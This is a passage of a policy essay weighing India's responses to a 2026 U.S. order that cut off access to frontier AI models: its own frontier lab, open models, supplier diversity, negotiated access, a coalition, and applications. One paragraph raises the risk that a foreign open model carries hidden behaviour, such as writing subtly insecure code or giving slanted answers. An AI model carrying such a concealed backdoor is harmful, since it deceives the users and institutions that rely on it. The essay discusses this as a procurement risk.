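Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed, one of Sarvam's investors, argued that talent and access to computing matter more than capital. The Mission's record supports him, since it has had trouble spending a much smaller budget. A start-up founder went further and said he would turn down $10 billion of government money for an Indian AI laboratory, according to Business Today's *'Blaming Infosys, Murthy, Nandan is misplaced'* (2026). Pai could reply that capital buys both talent and computing, through higher salaries and more chips. That is probably true over ten years, but hiring the talent within two or three would be harder, because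 few people anywhere have trained a frontier model and most of them already have well-paid jobs.

Spending on Pai's scale would also increase India's dependence on American chips before it reduced any other dependence. At $2.50 an hour each, ₹50,000 crore would rent about 240,000 Nvidia H100s for a year, more than six times the IndiaAI Mission's stock and nearly five times what the Biden administration's abandoned rule would have let India buy over three years. An Indian laboratory of this size would need the U.S. government's goodwill every time it expanded.

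Raghavan was still warning in November that foreign models could turn India into a digital colony, as Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported from a technology conference in Bengaluru. His longer-term reasons for building AI in India may be good, but they don't depend on the shutdown.

### Vembu's alternative: smaller and open models

Sridhar Vembu of Zoho responded to the order in a post quoted by Outlook Business, writing that "globalization is dead and Bharat [India] must find her own way ahead". His advice would cost much less to follow than Pai's. He wanted Indian organisations to use smaller models and open-source ones, including Chinese models.

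A company that has downloaded DeepSeek's model depends on DeepSeek only for new versions. If Chinese developers stop publishing models, India can keep using the old ones while it looks for an alternative. Adopting Chinese software is therefore a less odd response to a loss of sovereignty than it may seem.

Companies can also do this quickly. Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, reported that the AI start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek during the shutdown, and that Chinese open models took the top four places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. These examples are better evidence of speed than of security. OpenRouter's customers have already set up their software to change models easily, and using a model through the service doesn't give them a copy of it. Price must also explain some of the switching, because most Claude models were still available.

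TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) argued that open-weight models could replace closed American ones for many business and government uses, especially those that rely on local languages and specialist data. It found fewer proven alternatives for advanced programming, science, long agent tasks and frontier cybersecurity. An insurer that uses AI to sort claims could therefore switch with little loss, but CERT-In could not, because it wanted Mythos for being better than any other model at finding flaws.

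Another risk is that a Chinese developer has hidden something in the model. A copy on an isolated machine can't send data to China, but it could still write subtly insecure code or give slanted answers. Testing reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, so the objection is strongest for defence and weakest for routine office work. Chinese models are also politically difficult in India, where Sarvam faced a backlash when it began selling access to them.

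Vembu's two preferences can work together, since an Indian developer can adapt a foreign model. Media scholar Ethan Zuckerman has observed that some countries are considering native AI based on Chinese open-source code, according to UMass Amherst's *Ethan Zuckerman*. A country that does this gets a stronger starting point for less money but learns less about training from scratch, the knowledge Sarvam's founders care about most.

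### Several suppliers at once

Forrester thought the order exposed a more ordinary mistake, "single sourcing", or relying on one supplier. Like most consultants in June, it advised customers to keep tested alternatives ready.

Infosys sells something close to this. At its annual meeting on June 23, during the suspension, chief executive Salil Parekh told shareholders that the company's Topaz Fabric platform lets it work with any foundation model, according to Infosys' *The 45th Annual General Meeting* (2026). (A foundation model is a general model that companies adapt to particular tasks.)

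Using several AI suppliers protects a firm less if they are likely to fail together. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. If both are American and the most likely cause is a U.S. order covering all frontier models, the chance is close to 5%. A firm that pays for Claude, GPT and Gemini is well protected against a dispute between the U.S. government and Anthropic, which is roughly what happened in June, but has little protection against a general U.S. rule on foreign access.

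The simplest improvement is to run one of the backup models on the firm's own machines, which combines Forrester's advice with Vembu's. The firm would need to test it regularly, because an untested backup may fail when it is needed. Firms can also depend on AI models through their suppliers. A bank with no Anthropic account may still lose customer-service software that a vendor built on Claude. Forrester therefore suggested asking suppliers to list the AI models in their products and provide evidence that they have tested their own fallbacks.

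### Negotiated access

Indian officials mostly sought a diplomatic remedy. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models at the G7 summit in mid-June, and MeitY's S. Krishnan later told Seth about what he took to be an American assurance. A binding agreement would be extremely valuable because it is the only remedy that would keep the best models available to India without India having to build equally good ones.

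In June, however, Washington rejected Britain's request for an exemption from the order, according to DW. Britain is one of America's closest allies, and its AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5 before launch. India's membership of Pax Silica was therefore unlikely to secure it an exemption.

Supporters of negotiation can fairly say that Britain made its request during a crisis and without a prior agreement. The Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, has proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor", which TechRepublic described as a way to negotiate access under defined security conditions. For example, India might promise to check who uses a model and report misuse, and American officials would agree in advance not to restrict those users' access. This would address some of the concern behind the June order, but the United States could still withdraw, and smaller firms might never qualify.

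García Herrero and Dutta want India to negotiate from a stronger position. They call the wish for a sovereign frontier laboratory "right in spirit and unaffordable in fact" and propose a coalition in which Taiwan and South Korea would host the computing, the Gulf states would provide energy, Europe would contribute research and regulation, and India would contribute data and engineers. Bruegel's *Soumitra Dutta* page lists a September working paper that develops the idea, with shared computing as one of its main elements. India and France had already taken a very small first step in June by agreeing to set up a joint working group on AI governance.

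The two writers note that the coalition's combined economy would be larger than America's. Its share of the world's AI infrastructure, however, would be much smaller. The German economist Clemens Fuest, quoted by DW, put the American share at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, which leaves at most about 10% for everyone else. The coalition would also have to agree on what to train, where to train it and who could use it in an emergency. The coalition might give India more bargaining power over American suppliers within a few years. As a source of frontier models, it is at least as speculative as Pai's fund, although India would pay only part of the cost.

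### Nilekani's case for leading in uses

In 2024, long before the order, Infosys chairman Nandan Nilekani said at a Meta event in Bengaluru that India's goal should not be "one more LLM" (large language model). He argued that American companies could spend billions on large models, which Indians would use to produce training data, build small models quickly and become the "use-case capital of the world". TCS chairman N. Chandrasekaran has also argued that applications could create more value than competing to build the largest models.

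Critics attacked these remarks within a day of the shutdown, in an exchange reported by Business Today (2026). One social media user wrote that they had "aged like milk." The author Rajiv Malhotra criticised both Nilekani and Pai, even though Pai was now asking for far more government money than almost anyone else. A founder named Thirumalai defended the IT industry, pointing out that Americans don't blame IBM or Accenture for failing to build a large language model. His defence is fair to the companies, but it doesn't address whether Nilekani's advice was good for the country.

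Nilekani does not appear to have answered his critics directly. His prepared speech at the June 23 meeting, published as Nilekani (2026), does not mention Anthropic or the order. He came closest when he said that data governance should reflect a client's own obligations and not "the convenience of any external platform or provider". He also credited Infosys's many partnerships with giving it flexibility and resilience.

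He restated his position on August 6 at a policy forum in Delhi, arguing that chips, data centres and large models eventually become commodities and that the value moves to the applications built on them. He said India's best opportunity was to offer AI by voice and in Indian languages, using its experience with large public digital systems in fields such as farming and health care (IANS, *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution*, 2026). In October he made a remark more relevant to the cutoff, telling the Bloomberg New Economy Forum that nobody can "bottle this technology" because there will be many more chips and a huge number of companies. IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026), which reported the remark, does not connect it to the order.

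It would still be his best reply. If abilities spread quickly from one developer to the next, a government that withholds one model only delays access to them, and Indian users can switch to another supplier. In Anthropic's own tests, a Chinese model could find the same software flaws that had alarmed American officials, which fits this view. But Washington did withhold Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and an equivalent model next year doesn't much help a user who needs one this week.

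Nilekani's economic case is stronger than his critics acknowledge. Companies often struggle to make any model useful, and Business Today cited a late-2025 MIT Media Lab report that attributed the failure of 95% of AI pilots to poor integration. Another large model would not fix that. Nilekani has a business interest in this view, because Infosys earns its money from integration.

Nilekani's plan for getting value from AI doesn't by itself protect India from a cutoff, because every application needs a model. If India becomes the world's leading user of AI and runs most of it on closed American models, the next order will do more harm than the last one. The plan would survive another cutoff like the one on June 12 with little trouble if India ran the same applications on models it holds, or could switch between models. His 2024 suggestion to build small models would help with this, because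 the models would remain in India after training. Companies would have to choose their source of training data carefully, since Anthropic designed Fable 5 to block customers from copying its abilities on a large scale.

### How the remedies compare

The rivals differ most in how much capability they keep and what a foreign government could still take away. The times below are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Cost | Time to take effect | Capability kept after a cutoff | Remaining foreign exposure |
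|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian frontier model | ₹50,000 crore a year in Pai's plan | Many years | High only if the effort succeeds | Imported chips |
| Indian model of Sarvam's current size | Hundreds of crores of rupees | Available now | Good in Indian languages, weak in hard programming | Chips for growth |
| Downloaded open models | Chips, electricity and engineers | Days for a trial, months for a bank | Good for many tasks, weaker on the hardest | Chips and future releases |
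| Several suppliers | Repeated testing and rewriting | Months to prepare, minutes to switch | Near the frontier if one supplier survives | High if all are American |
| Negotiated access | Diplomatic concessions and security checks | Months or years | Full, if the agreement holds | Washington can change its mind |
| Coalition | Shared, with no published estimate | Many years | Unknown | Chips and the other members |
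| Leading in uses | No separate cost for protection | Already under way | Whatever the chosen model offers | Same as the chosen model |

A downloaded model and tested software for switching to it would protect most Indian companies from a repeat of the June order sooner and more cheaply than a new Indian model would. For these companies, the claim that no cheaper remedy would work as well is therefore false. Surya's claim of "no alternative" is especially hard to defend because companies were already using alternatives during the suspension.

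The claim is more convincing for defence, where officials may not trust a foreign-built model even on their own machines. It would also become stronger if Chinese and American developers stopped publishing good open models. India could still run the models it had but could not improve them much, and assembling a team that could train replacements would take years. Employing such a team now is reasonable insurance, and it need not cost anything like ₹50,000 crore a year. The discount on computing that helped Sarvam train its first large models from scratch came to about ₹99 crore, roughly one five-hundredth of that.
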